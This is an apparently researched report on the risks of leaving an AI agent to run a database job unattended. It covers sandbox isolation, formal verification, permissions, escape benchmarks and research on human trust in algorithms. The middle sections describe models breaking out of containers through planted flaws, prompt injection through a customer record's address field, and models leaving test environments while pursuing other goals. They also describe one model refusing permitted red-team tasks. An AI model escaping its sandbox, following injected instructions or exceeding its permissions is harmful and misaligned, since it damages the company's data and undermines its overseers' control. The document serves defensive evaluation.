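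*Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) places these designs on a spectrum according to how much work they move out of the host's kernel. An ordinary container's trusted computing base includes that entire kernel. The kernel stays in the trusted computing base of the other two designs, because it still runs underneath them and, as *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) observes, all three depend on the host's operating system for some functions. The other two designs also add code, but they put most of the host's kernel out of the agent's direct reach, so a single flaw there is less likely to let the agent escape.

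The type of sandbox does not determine how safe a particular product is. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that virtual machines are not automatically safer, because the code that simulates a device can be more complicated than a simple system call. gVisor's developers have a product to defend, but *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) also gives reason not to judge a product by its type. It compared five products on measures including how much of the host each exposes, what information it leaks, its history of known flaws and how quickly fixes arrive. Architecture clearly distinguished the types of sandbox but not products of the same type, and no single measure was enough to rank the products. A company choosing between two microVM products might therefore learn more from how quickly each one installs fixes than from its architecture.

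None of these designs fully prevents leaks through shared hardware. Two programs that use the same processor may be able to learn about each other from delays in its cache, the small, fast memory that holds recent data. gVisor leaves this problem to the host. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, avoids much of it by how it allocates hardware. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* says the company never lets different customers' virtual machines share the two levels of cache closest to the processor.

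### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Testers can find flaws in a sandbox, but they cannot try every possible input to show that there are none. A mathematical proof can cover every input. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues illustrate the limits of testing with a program that divides *x* by *y* if *x* is smaller than *y*, and otherwise divides *y* by *x*. Two tests, *x* = 4 with *y* = 2 and *x* = 8 with *y* = 16, run every line of the program without a problem. But with *x* = −1 and *y* = 0, the program divides by zero.

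In 2009, the team completed such a proof for seL4, a microkernel, which is a kernel containing only the code that needs full control of the hardware. seL4 had 8,700 lines in the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code, which corresponds closely to the processor's own instructions. The team wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do and a more detailed one of how. They then proved that the C code follows the detailed specification and that the detailed specification follows the abstract one.

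Each proof has the same basic form. Let *R*(*s*, *σ*) mean that a state *s* of the code matches a state *σ* of the specification. The team proved that, for every operation:

if *R*(*s*, *σ*) holds and the code can move from *s* to *s*′, then the specification allows a move from *σ* to some *σ*′ for which *R*(*s*′, *σ*′) holds.

If the code starts in a state that matches the specification, it will still match after every operation, so the kernel can never do something that the specification forbids. A computer program, Isabelle/HOL, checked every step of the proof.

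The proof rules out several common kinds of attack, including those that overflow a block of memory to insert hostile code. Klein and colleagues modelled the programs that run on the kernel as changing the memory available to them in any way, so the proof covers behaviour that is "benign, buggy, or malicious". The guarantee therefore does not weaken when a more capable agent replaces a less capable one, as long as the proof's assumptions still hold. A company that relies on tests has to repeat them for each new model.

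The stage of the proof that compared the C code with the detailed specification also uncovered 160 bugs, only 16 of which had turned up in testing, early use or automated analysis. But the proof took about 20 person-years, including the development of reusable tools, and the team estimated that a similar kernel would take six. One later change affected less than 5% of the code, but re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year because the change altered how permissions worked throughout it.

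The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, assembly code, start-up code and compiler were correct. The assumption about the compiler mattered because Thompson had hidden his Trojan horse in one. The team has since removed that assumption for some processors by checking the compiled binary against the C code. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the other three assumptions remain, along with the assumption that devices able to write directly to memory behave properly. A separate proof that secrets do not leak excludes timing channels, which include some of the covert channels that worried Lampson. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes continuing work on timing channels and on a version for multicore processors.

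People can also build an unsafe system on a verified kernel. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns that the proofs do not cover every configuration of seL4, and that isolation depends on how engineers design the rest of the system and start it up. If they connect two components that should be separate, the kernel will correctly pass data between them.

Verified isolation has since reached the commercial cloud. In June 2026, AWS made its Nitro Isolation Engine available on all servers that use its Graviton5 processor. The engine is a small part of the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, and the rest of the hypervisor can reach a customer's data only through it. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi calls the result the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. The proofs show that the verified operations match their specification, do not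 crash or misuse memory, and prevent others from reading or changing each virtual machine's private data.

The confidentiality proof uses a version of a property called noninterference. Suppose two states of the system differ only in one customer's private data, so an outside observer cannot tell them apart. Under noninterference, the observer still cannot tell them apart after the system's next step, except through information that the specification deliberately releases. If this holds for every step, the observer never learns the private data through anything the model includes.

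Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who worked on the verification, reported in 2026 that the models and proofs had grown to about 330,000 lines, from 260,000 when *Nitro Isolation Engine* announced the project in 2025. The models and proofs cover the main operations for creating, running and shutting down virtual machines. They do not yet cover the management of some hardware devices or the virtual interrupt controller, which signals events to a virtual machine. The proofs also assume that the hardware is correct, as well as the compiler for Rust, the language the engine is written in. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs.

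If the company ran its agent in one of these virtual machines, it would have strong evidence that the agent could not read another customer's memory. But the agent could still damage the company's own database without leaving the virtual machine, because the company has given it the password.

### What an agent can do inside the boundary

A sandbox doesn't make an agent use its access well. The developers of gVisor acknowledge that someone who takes over a program inside the sandbox still has whatever access the sandbox allows. In their documentation, they also advise users to always be careful about what data they make available to a container.

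This leaves two sources of loss. If *p*ₒ is the probability that the agent gets out and does harm elsewhere, *L*ₒ is the average loss when it does, and *p*ᵢ and *L*ᵢ are the corresponding figures for harm inside the boundary, then the expected loss per job is roughly

*p*ₒ*L*ₒ + *p*ᵢ*L*ᵢ.

Suppose the agent escapes the sandbox and does harm on one night in 10,000, at a cost of $1 million, and misuses its permitted access on one night in 200, at a cost of $50,000. The expected loss per night is $100 from escape and $250 from misuse. A perfect sandbox would remove only the $100. These numbers are invented, and escape might be the larger risk for a company whose agent had little access to anything valuable. But production work involves granting access to something valuable, so strengthening the sandbox eventually stops helping much.

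The table shows how this applies to the overnight job.

| Permission | Why the agent needs it | Harm it could do without escaping | How to limit the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer records | To find duplicates | Copy personal details into a log or a message | Hide columns that the job does not use |
| Edit customer records | To merge duplicates | Merge two different people who share a name | Keep the old values, and check a sample |
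| Create the address table | To give the addresses a new home | Fill the disk, or attach addresses to the wrong customers | Set a size limit, and compare totals |
| Delete duplicate records | To remove the leftovers | Delete the only copy of a record | Let the agent mark records, and delete them later |
| Change the structure of existing tables | To remove the old address columns | Break the shop's website, which still reads them | Leave the old columns until engineers have updated the website |
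| Contact the model's servers | To choose each command | Send confidential records outside the company | Use a model on the company's machines, or agree terms with the developer |
| Open the backup store | It doesn't | Destroy the means of recovery | Refuse access |
| Create accounts or change permissions | It doesn't | Give itself any of the permissions above | Refuse access |

The company loses nothing by refusing the last two permissions, and doing so would prevent some of the worst outcomes. The others are harder to prevent. The same database operation merges two records for one Maria Lopez or the records of two different women with that name. Either way, it is an edit to customer records that the agent has permission to make. An access rule can specify which tables the agent may edit and how quickly, but it can't determine whether two records belong to the same person.

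Checks on the result can catch some of these mistakes. The company could confirm that every order still belongs to a customer and that the total number of orders has not changed. Merging the two women's records would pass both checks, because all their orders would still exist, though some would be under the wrong name. Someone could add a rule that customers with different birth dates must stay separate, but only if they had thought of that mistake.

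Making changes reversible protects against more mistakes, including some that nobody expected. Many databases can group changes into a transaction and apply either all of them or none. Rashidi describes a sandbox that applies the same idea to an agent's actions. Its designers reported that every attempt to reverse those actions succeeded in their own tests. But once customers have placed new orders based on the changed records, restoring the old records may damage those orders.

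A customer might also type instructions to an AI model into a record's address field, and the agent might follow them. This attack, called prompt injection, could make a well-behaved agent harm the company without anyone breaking into the sandbox. Restricting outgoing connections limits the damage, but the agent would still have permission to edit and delete records.

Research gives companies little help in choosing between stronger isolation and narrower permissions. Rashidi found that researchers usually test each kind of defence against attackers, but almost never compare the two on the same benchmark. Qu and colleagues measured harmless-looking actions by coding agents that go beyond the user's request, but none of the access control papers in Rashidi's review addresses such actions. One paper in the review examined 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, and found that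 users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions. It proposes having agents stage their changes so that users can inspect and correct them before they take effect.

Every access-control system in the review also depends on people writing its rules correctly. Even a formally verified sandbox would enforce a misconfigured rule. Narrower permissions can still reduce the evidence a company needs about the agent itself before leaving it unattended, as long as the permissions are as narrow as the company believes.

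### Testing whether models can get out

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks that test whether AI models can find and use a sandbox's weaknesses. The researchers, most of them from the UK government's AI Security Institute, put a model in a container and asked it to read a file on the host outside. The host was itself a virtual machine, so a model that succeeded would still be inside an outer sandbox.

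The researchers planted a weakness in each task. Some were misconfigurations, such as excessive permissions, and others were known flaws in the kernel or the software that runs containers. A security specialist rated the tasks by how long an expert would need, from 1 (less than ten minutes) to 5 (one to two hours), and two others largely agreed with the ratings.

Each model attempted each task five times, using up to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt. The strongest models in the original study, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, usually succeeded at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, each succeeded in 14 of 35 runs (40%). Neither succeeded at level 4 or 5. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, succeeded in 18% of all its runs, compared with about half for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

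The failures at levels 4 and 5 gave only limited reassurance. Each model made five attempts at each of the five tasks at those levels, or 25 in total. Even if the attempts had been independent, no successes in 25 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%, by the statistical method Marchand and colleagues used. They also found that success rose steadily with the number of tokens a model could use. Many of the attempts cost only about a dollar each, so a determined attacker could afford a lot of them.

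About two months after publishing their first results, the researchers tested newer models with 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original budget. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts. In each of its 14 failed runs, it had crashed its own sandbox while trying to break out. The larger budget does not explain all of the improvement, since three other new models had the same budget and each failed in at least 30 runs. Mythos Preview came out less than five months after Opus 4.5, so a company that had assumed AI models could not solve the hardest tasks would have been wrong within half a year.

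The crashes could also do harm in a production system if the sandbox shared a computer with something important. In some runs, the whole virtual machine stopped responding, as well as the container. Marchand and colleagues counted the crashes as failed escapes, reasoning that a crash would attract attention and stop the agent.

### What the benchmark does not measure

SandboxEscapeBench does not measure how often a model would escape a well-configured sandbox. The researchers put a known way out in every task. Software makers have fixed the known flaws, some of them years ago, so a company that installs updates should not have them. No one was monitoring the container or trying to stop the model. All the tasks started in containers, and the researchers excluded escapes from virtual machines, so the results do not measure how the same models would do against a microVM.

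In other ways, the benchmark may make escape look harder than it is. The models had no web search tool and used a fairly simple agent design. The tasks also cover only known weaknesses, whereas a real sandbox may have undiscovered flaws. A model that could find such flaws would be dangerous even to a company that had installed every update.

Misconfigurations are also common outside laboratories. The easiest tasks resemble mistakes that people make when they set up developer tools or build an agent in a hurry. The researchers themselves left four unintended ways out while developing the benchmark, including two through default settings in the surrounding virtual machine. Models found and used these routes, and the researchers closed them, but few companies examine their agents' records as closely as people who are studying escape.

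The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a model would try to escape if nobody asked it to. The researchers told each model that it was in a container and that its goal was to get out. They also told it that it was a well-intentioned security researcher with permission to do whatever the challenge required. A model that follows these instructions is cooperating with the user, and the same model might stay in the container during a database job.

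Some models were reluctant even with permission. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused four of the 18 tasks in its first response, and used language typical of refusals later on in about 46% of its runs, though models often carried on after objecting. When it failed, it had usually given up before using up its budget. It succeeded in 27% of its runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. The researchers suspect that changes in training weakened its skills as an agent, but some of the drop may reflect unwillingness, so a low score doesn't prove that a model can't escape.

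A model's willingness to leave a sandbox is hard to test because it depends on the situation. A model that would never set out to escape might still cross a boundary that blocks the result its user wants, and models have sometimes left test environments while working on other goals. The company needs evidence about how the agent behaves when its permitted methods fail, for instance when it is told to delete a table but its account cannot do so.

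Marchand and colleagues recommend treating an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default. They cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use at least a virtual machine, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary permissions. Careful configuration would have removed some of the weaknesses in the benchmark, and installing updates promptly would have removed most of the rest. An additional boundary helps when someone has neglected either.

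Rashidi describes attacks on real products at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest with a category for coding agents. Contestants had to attack through ordinary use, such as asking an agent to work with a malicious file, and could not rely on modes that switch off permissions. They demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three target products, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, although the vendors already knew about some of them. A company should therefore install updates to the agent's software promptly and set the agent's permissions in the database as well as in the agent, so that the database can block a forbidden command even if an attacker controls the agent.

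## Experiments comparing trust in people and in machines

Long before AI agents existed, psychologists began testing whether people judge machines' mistakes more harshly than human mistakes. They mostly did this by letting participants choose between a person's forecasts and those of a statistical formula. The two best-known sets of experiments seem to reach opposite conclusions.

### Algorithm aversion

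Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to act as university admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done compared with their classmates. The participants and a statistical model used the same information, such as test scores and work experience. One group made 15 forecasts and saw how accurate they were, one saw only the model's results, one saw both, and one saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the right answer.

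The model was the better bet, because people's errors were at least 15% larger on average. But people who had seen the model's results, and therefore its mistakes, were much less likely to bet on it. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to bet on themselves. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. The corresponding drop in people's confidence in their own forecasts, from 2.70 to 2.47, was small enough to be due to chance.

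The researchers repeated the experiment with the task of ranking American states by their number of airline passengers, in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model's results still made people less likely to choose it. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both the human and the model forecasts saw the model do better. Even this group was generally less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen its results. The difference was too small to rule out chance in one airline study with 410 people, but it was clear in a repeat with 1,036.

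The effect also appeared when 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in one's own judgement cannot fully explain it. People also thought the model more likely than a person to make a perfect forecast, so wanting a perfect forecast doesn't fully explain the effect either. But people who had seen no results expected too much of the model, guessing that it would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right when it ranked only six.

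Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. This belief could justify some of the difference in how people treat agents and engineers. An engineer who deletes the wrong table will probably remember it, while an agent that starts each job with no memory may repeat the mistake. One mistake may therefore be better evidence about the agent's future work than about the engineer's. But the belief doesn't justify the choices in these experiments, where people had good reason to expect the model to keep doing better. In the larger airline study, the model's forecasts would have earned people 49 cents on average, compared with 30 cents for their own.

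### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice and changed only the description of where it came from. They measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A weight of 0 means someone ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. For example, if someone guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, receives the advice "163" and changes the guess to 152, the weight given to the advice is 9/20, or 0.45.

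In the first experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph. All received the same advice, "163 pounds", which was one pound below the truth. The average weight on advice was 0.45 when the researchers attributed it to an algorithm and 0.30 when they attributed it to other people. People also gave more weight to the algorithm's advice when they forecast the popularity of songs (0.37 versus 0.21) and how much one stranger would like another on a date (0.38 versus 0.26). Both descriptions of the advice were true, because the algorithm only averaged other people's estimates.

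Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, many of them reached through a mailing list for specialists in judgement and decision-making, to predict the dating result. On average, the researchers predicted the opposite, that people would give more weight to advice from people.

The two sets of findings are compatible. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen any results tended to prefer the model or have no preference. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing any results, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant and 66% chose it over themselves. People seem fairly willing to rely on an algorithm at first, and lose confidence when they see it fail. A company might therefore approve an agent too easily and then abandon it too quickly after the agent's first visible mistake, even if the company's engineers had been making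 worse mistakes.

The drop from 88% to 66% also suggests that people at a company may disagree about the agent even if they have the same information. A manager assigning the overnight job compares the agent with another person, while the engineer who would otherwise do the work compares the agent with their own ability, which people tend to overrate.

Expertise may add to the engineer's reluctance. In another experiment, 70 national security professionals gave less weight to advice than 301 members of the public did, whatever its source. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals largely ignored it, so their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. But the groups also differed in other ways. For example, nearly all the professionals were men, compared with about half of the public sample.

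### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines many studies by converting their results to a common scale. Three meta-analyses published in 2025 compare how people respond to AI and to humans. A common measure in such work is Cohen's *d*, which for this comparison is

*d* = (average response to AI − average response to a human) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how much responses vary from person to person. A negative *d* means that people responded better to the human.

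Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average *d* of −0.21, a small effect in favour of humans. If people rated an AI and a human on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of one point, the AI's average would be about a fifth of a point lower. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the human would be higher than one of the AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. In the photograph experiment, Logg and colleagues found an effect twice as large, but in favour of the algorithm.

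The average also covers very different situations. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots, and more negative responses in transport and public safety than in business and management. Aversion declined over the two decades of research they cover and was close to zero in the most recent years, particularly when researchers asked about competence or performance. It was also smaller in more realistic studies, so artificial experiments may account for some of the aversion in the literature.

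Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to explain why some studies find that people are averse to AI and others find that people appreciate it. They combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Coders rated whether AI seemed more capable than humans at each task and whether the task seemed to need personal treatment. On average, people preferred AI only when it seemed more capable and the task did not seem to need personal treatment (*d* = 0.27). Otherwise they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50).

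MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales but are reluctant to use it for diagnosing skin cancer, even though it does so at least as well as people. They are reluctant because they want a diagnosis to take account of them as individuals. A recruiter may see sorting applications as impersonal work that suits AI, while the applicants find it very personal.

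The table gives a further breakdown of the results from the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, excluding eight outliers. The last column gives the range that should contain the true effect in a new study of the same kind about 80% of the time.

| How the task seemed to the coders | Average *d* | Range for a new study |
|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, little need for personal treatment | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
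| AI more capable, personal treatment needed | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| AI less capable, personal treatment needed | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| AI less capable, little need for personal treatment | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Merging duplicate records needs little personal treatment, so by this account the managers' preference would depend mainly on whether they think the agent is better at it than an engineer. But three of the four ranges include zero, so the two ratings don't reliably predict the preference in any particular case. The newest articles in the analysis date from 2022, before companies could give a job like this to an AI agent. In the analysis, appreciation was also stronger in what people said than in what they did, and stronger for robots than for algorithms. The result for robots seems to conflict with that of Zehnle and colleagues, who found that people respond worst to robots.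 The difference may arise because Zehnle and colleagues concentrated on studies of consumers.

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 results from more than 119,000 people and found "a small, decreasing reluctance to accept AI". They argue that people may see AI either as a tool, which they judge by its usefulness and cost, or as an agent that makes its own decisions. If they see it as an agent, its social features and how much control they keep over it also matter. A company might therefore accept a program that suggests which records to merge but hesitate to use one that merges them itself, even if both make the same choices.

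All three meta-analyses suggest that any general preference for people is weak, but their findings are probably not independent, because they draw on the same research literature. An average near zero can also hide strong preferences on both sides. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people were about equally divided when they chose between a human and an algorithm in a variety of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not change their minds.

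### Risk from people and risk from chance

Experiments on betrayal give a reason to doubt that people find it easy to trust other people. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, offered students a choice between a certain $10 and a gamble that would pay either $15 or $8. In one version, another student decided the outcome, and could either give both players $15 or take $22 and leave the first player with $8. Another version had the same possible payments for both players, but a draw from an urn of marbles decided the outcome.

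The researchers asked each first player how likely the $15 had to be for them to take the gamble. Someone who cared only about their average winnings would accept any probability above 2/7, or about 29%. On average, players asked for 32% when the urn decided and 54% when another student did. In a third version, with an urn and no second player, the average was 37%, so the presence of someone else who stood to gain does not explain the difference.

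Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute it to betrayal aversion, an extra dislike of losing because somebody has broken one's trust. If *U*ₛ, *U*ᵍ and *U*ᵇ are the values a player places on the sure payment, the good outcome and the bad outcome, the lowest acceptable probability is

*p* = (*U*ₛ − *U*ᵇ) / (*U*ᵍ − *U*ᵇ).

Betrayal makes the bad outcome feel worse, which lowers *U*ᵇ and raises *p*. If players value the $10 and the $15 at face value, the $8 would have to feel like roughly $7.60 when it came from the urn and $4.10 when it came from another student to produce the average answers, a difference of about $3.50 due to betrayal.

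Players may instead have disliked giving up control to another person, or having to judge a stranger's character. Bohnet and Zeckhauser favor betrayal as the explanation because, in other experiments, employers paid to punish employees who had taken a high wage and then shirked. A dislike of losing control would not explain that punishment. The original experiment involved only 145 people, all students, but Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, in *Betrayal Aversion*, found the same general pattern in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States.

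These results are evidence against a simple preference for people. If managers think of an agent as a machine that sometimes fails, they might accept a risk from it that they would refuse from a person who could cheat them. However, an urn differs from an AI agent, and how people classify the agent may matter. Li and colleagues cite Vanneste and Puranam (2024), who found that people show more betrayal aversion towards AI when they see it as an agent.

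The game also differs from the overnight job because the second student gained $7 by betraying the first, whereas an engineer gains nothing by merging the wrong records. The closest comparison would be an engineer who could sell the customer list. Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, studied honest errors. People may therefore be especially hard on machines for mistakes and on other people for betrayal, so whether managers prefer the agent could depend on which failure they have in mind.

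### Does distrust of people lead to trust in AI?

Someone who distrusts other people might turn to AI as the better option. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call this "deferred trust". They gave 55 students at the University of La Sabana in Colombia 30 situations in which to seek guidance, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge. The students chose an adult 35% of the time, an AI chatbot 28% and a peer 25%. The remaining choices were priests and voice assistants.

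Students who had said beforehand that they trusted adults, peers or priests less were more likely to choose AI in the three situations that the researchers examined most closely. But the statistical models behind this finding predicted individual choices poorly. The probability that they ranked a random student who chose AI above a random student who did not was between 0.54 and 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A separate model for identifying the group of students who chose AI most often across all 30 situations did better, scoring 0.74. The study cannot show that distrust of people causes trust in AI, because the researchers did not change anyone's level of trust. On average, the students had reported trusting both adults and peers more than AI.

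The same researchers gave 102 students at the university a simpler choice in *A race to belief* (2025). For each of 30 situations, students moved a slider between an AI chatbot and a human. They favoured AI for facts and people for social matters, which fits the distinction that Qin and colleagues draw. The researchers analysed choices and response times with a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to decide. They estimated the starting point at 0.52, where 0.5 is neutral, which suggests that students began with no general preference for either source and that their preferences came from how they thought about each situation. But the AI was always on the left of the screen, so the experiment could not separate a preference for AI from a preference for that side.

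### Handing over an action

Most of these experiments concern forecasts or advice, and people might require more trust before they delegate an action.

*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) criticizes much of the research on delegation for asking people what they would do, and instead observes which roles people choose while they work through a task with an AI. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) applies a similar approach to the kinds of operation in the overnight job. Its interface lets people create, read, change or delete records themselves or hand the operation to an agent, so researchers can see when they delegate. Because deleting is harder to undo than reading, researchers can also compare delegation at different levels of risk.

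In other experiments, people delegate to simple programs in economic games. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes research in which people bargained more fairly when they programmed an agent to act for them. Programming it in advance commits them to a plan and leaves less room to react emotionally to what others do. In another experiment, groups had to reach a shared target through such agents, and most participants said afterwards they would rather play the game themselves. The review suggests that unequal winnings may explain this. People may therefore dislike delegating even when it makes them more consistent.

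Keeping some control seems to make people more willing to use a machine. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst and colleagues, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Respondents to *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* often wanted an AI agent to do most of a task while they kept the final say. For the overnight job, approving the list of proposed merges the evening before might make an engineer more willing to delegate, though He and colleagues found that taking part in planning did not correct misplaced trust.

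### Do security guarantees change people's trust?

The experiments above varied who gave the advice, who decided the outcome, or what people knew about past results. None varied how well the agent was contained, so they cannot show whether a sandbox makes people more willing to delegate.

The nearest evidence is self-reported. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 55.1% of the software practitioners surveyed said they were more likely to grant an agent permission when safeguards constrained risky actions, and 57.0% said they were more likely to when they trusted the tool or its vendor because of experience or reputation. One interviewee said an agent had asked to delete the computer's C drive despite operating in a confined environment. This person relied on backups and Git, which keeps earlier versions of files, to recover from mistakes, and preferred to carry out any justified deletion personally.

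These answers suggest that many practitioners want safeguards as well as a good record, but people may not know what changes their decisions. An experiment could test the effect of safeguards by offering everyone the same agent for the same job and randomly varying the description of its limits. Researchers would tell some participants that the agent had full access to the database and the backups, and others that it ran in a sandbox and could not reach the backups. They would need to measure both whether people delegated the job and how well they expected the agent to behave, because under the model of Mayer and colleagues, tighter limits could change delegation without changing expectations.

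The experiment should also offer some participants an engineer under the same two sets of limits. If limits increased delegation equally for the agent and the engineer, people would probably be responding to the size of the possible loss. A larger increase for the agent would suggest that they treat containment as a substitute for something they expect from a person, such as good judgement or a conscience. Reliably detecting an effect of *d* = 0.21 between two groups takes about 700 people, but this study would need about 2,800 to detect a difference of that size between the agent's increase and the engineer's.

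## What surveys say about trust in AI agents

Surveys can reach far more people than most experiments, but many ask about "AI" without specifying what it would do. Someone might worry that AI will take jobs, trust a chatbot's answers about gardening, and refuse to let an agent delete a file. Surveys therefore need separate questions about general worry, trust in answers, and willingness to let AI act alone.

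### The public

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 American adults by telephone between March 19 and 23. Of these, 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI. When asked how much of the time they thought they could "trust the information generated by AI", 21% answered most or almost all of the time, 49% only some of the time and 27% hardly ever.

High concern did not always mean low trust. People who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely to be very concerned than people who knew hardly anything (50% versus 31%), but they were also about twice as likely to trust its information at least most of the time (25% versus 12%). Trust varied with age much more than concern did. Among adults born from 1997 to 2008, 78% were concerned and 26% trusted AI's information at least most of the time, compared with 72% and 6% of those born from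 1928 to 1945.

People are also using AI more without trusting it more. Between Quinnipiac's polls of April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, while trust in its information barely changed. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) describes a similar rise in everyday use. The share of adults who never used AI fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November. People can use AI often without trusting it much if the stakes are small, as when they ask a chatbot for a recipe.

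Surveys in other countries also find mixed attitudes. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* that 66% of people across 47 countries use AI regularly, but about half feel they do not understand it. The consulting firm KPMG helped fund the study, though a University of Melbourne team conducted it independently. The polling company Ipsos surveys 32 countries each year. Its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that excitement and nervousness were almost equally common, and that the same people often felt both.

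Few survey questions put to the public are about AI that acts alone. Quinnipiac asked people whether they would be willing to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules, and 80% said no while 15% said yes. However, someone who would refuse to take orders from an AI might still be happy to tell an agent to merge customer records.

### Comparisons between AI and people

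People who report low trust in AI may not trust humans much either, so a low figure does not show that they would prefer a human. Two polls compared trust in AI and trust in humans directly, with conflicting results.

Quinnipiac asked people what they would rely on to read medical scans if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Even then, only 3% chose the AI alone, while 14% chose the human alone and 81% chose a combination of both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of distrust in AI. But few people wanted the human alone either, and asking for both is reasonable if the doctor and the AI miss different things. For an overnight job, using both would require a company to pay an engineer to work through the night.

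Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports that 54% of respondents agreed that they trusted AI not to discriminate against any group of people, while 45% agreed that they trusted people not to. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reprints both statements. The result shows that the preference for humans depends on which failure the question brings to mind, as the experiments on errors and betrayal also suggest. It does not show that anyone would trust an AI over a particular colleague they know to be fair, because the statement was about people in general.

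The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that about three in four developers in a 2025 survey would ask a person for help if they did not trust an AI's answer. This is weak evidence that developers trust people more than AI, because the question covered only cases where they already distrusted the AI's answer. A fairer survey would also cover where developers turn when they doubt a colleague.

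### Software developers

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, runs one of the largest surveys of developers. Its *Developer Survey 2026* received responses from 30,903 people in 169 countries, 14,304 of whom answered a question about how much they trusted "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their work. The table shows their answers and what each might imply for the overnight job.

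| Answer | Share | Would this person leave the agent to do the job? |
|---|---|---|
| "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" | 48.0% | Perhaps, if a check in the morning is easy and early enough |
| "I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions" | 16.3% | Perhaps, if an engineer has already decided which records to merge |
| "I trust it for low-risk work tasks only" | 16.3% | Only if the company could undo any damage |
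| "I do not trust it for most work tasks" | 12.3% | Probably not |
| "I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions" | 6.6% | Probably |
| Not sure, or does not use AI tools | 0.5% | Unknown |

The 6.6% figure does not show how many developers would let an agent work unattended. The answers overlap, but each person could give only one, so a developer who trusts AI with important decisions as long as the results are easy to verify could reasonably have chosen the first answer. The question also concerns output, which someone can inspect before using it, whereas an agent's action, such as deleting a record, can take effect before anyone inspects it.

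Stack Overflow reports that 87% of developers had some trust in AI's output in 2026, up from 31% the year before. Most of that increase probably comes from a change in the answer choices. The 87% includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks and people who trust it when they can check the result. In the 2025 survey, according to Tech Brew (2025), 46% of developers distrusted AI's accuracy, up from 31% in 2024. Many of them could have chosen "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their minds.

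Developers use AI much less to run production systems than to write code. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know well, and 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. Caution may explain part of the gap, but many developers have no responsibility for production systems, or work for companies that forbid such use. The 20% may also include people who ask a chatbot what an error message means and fix the problem themselves.

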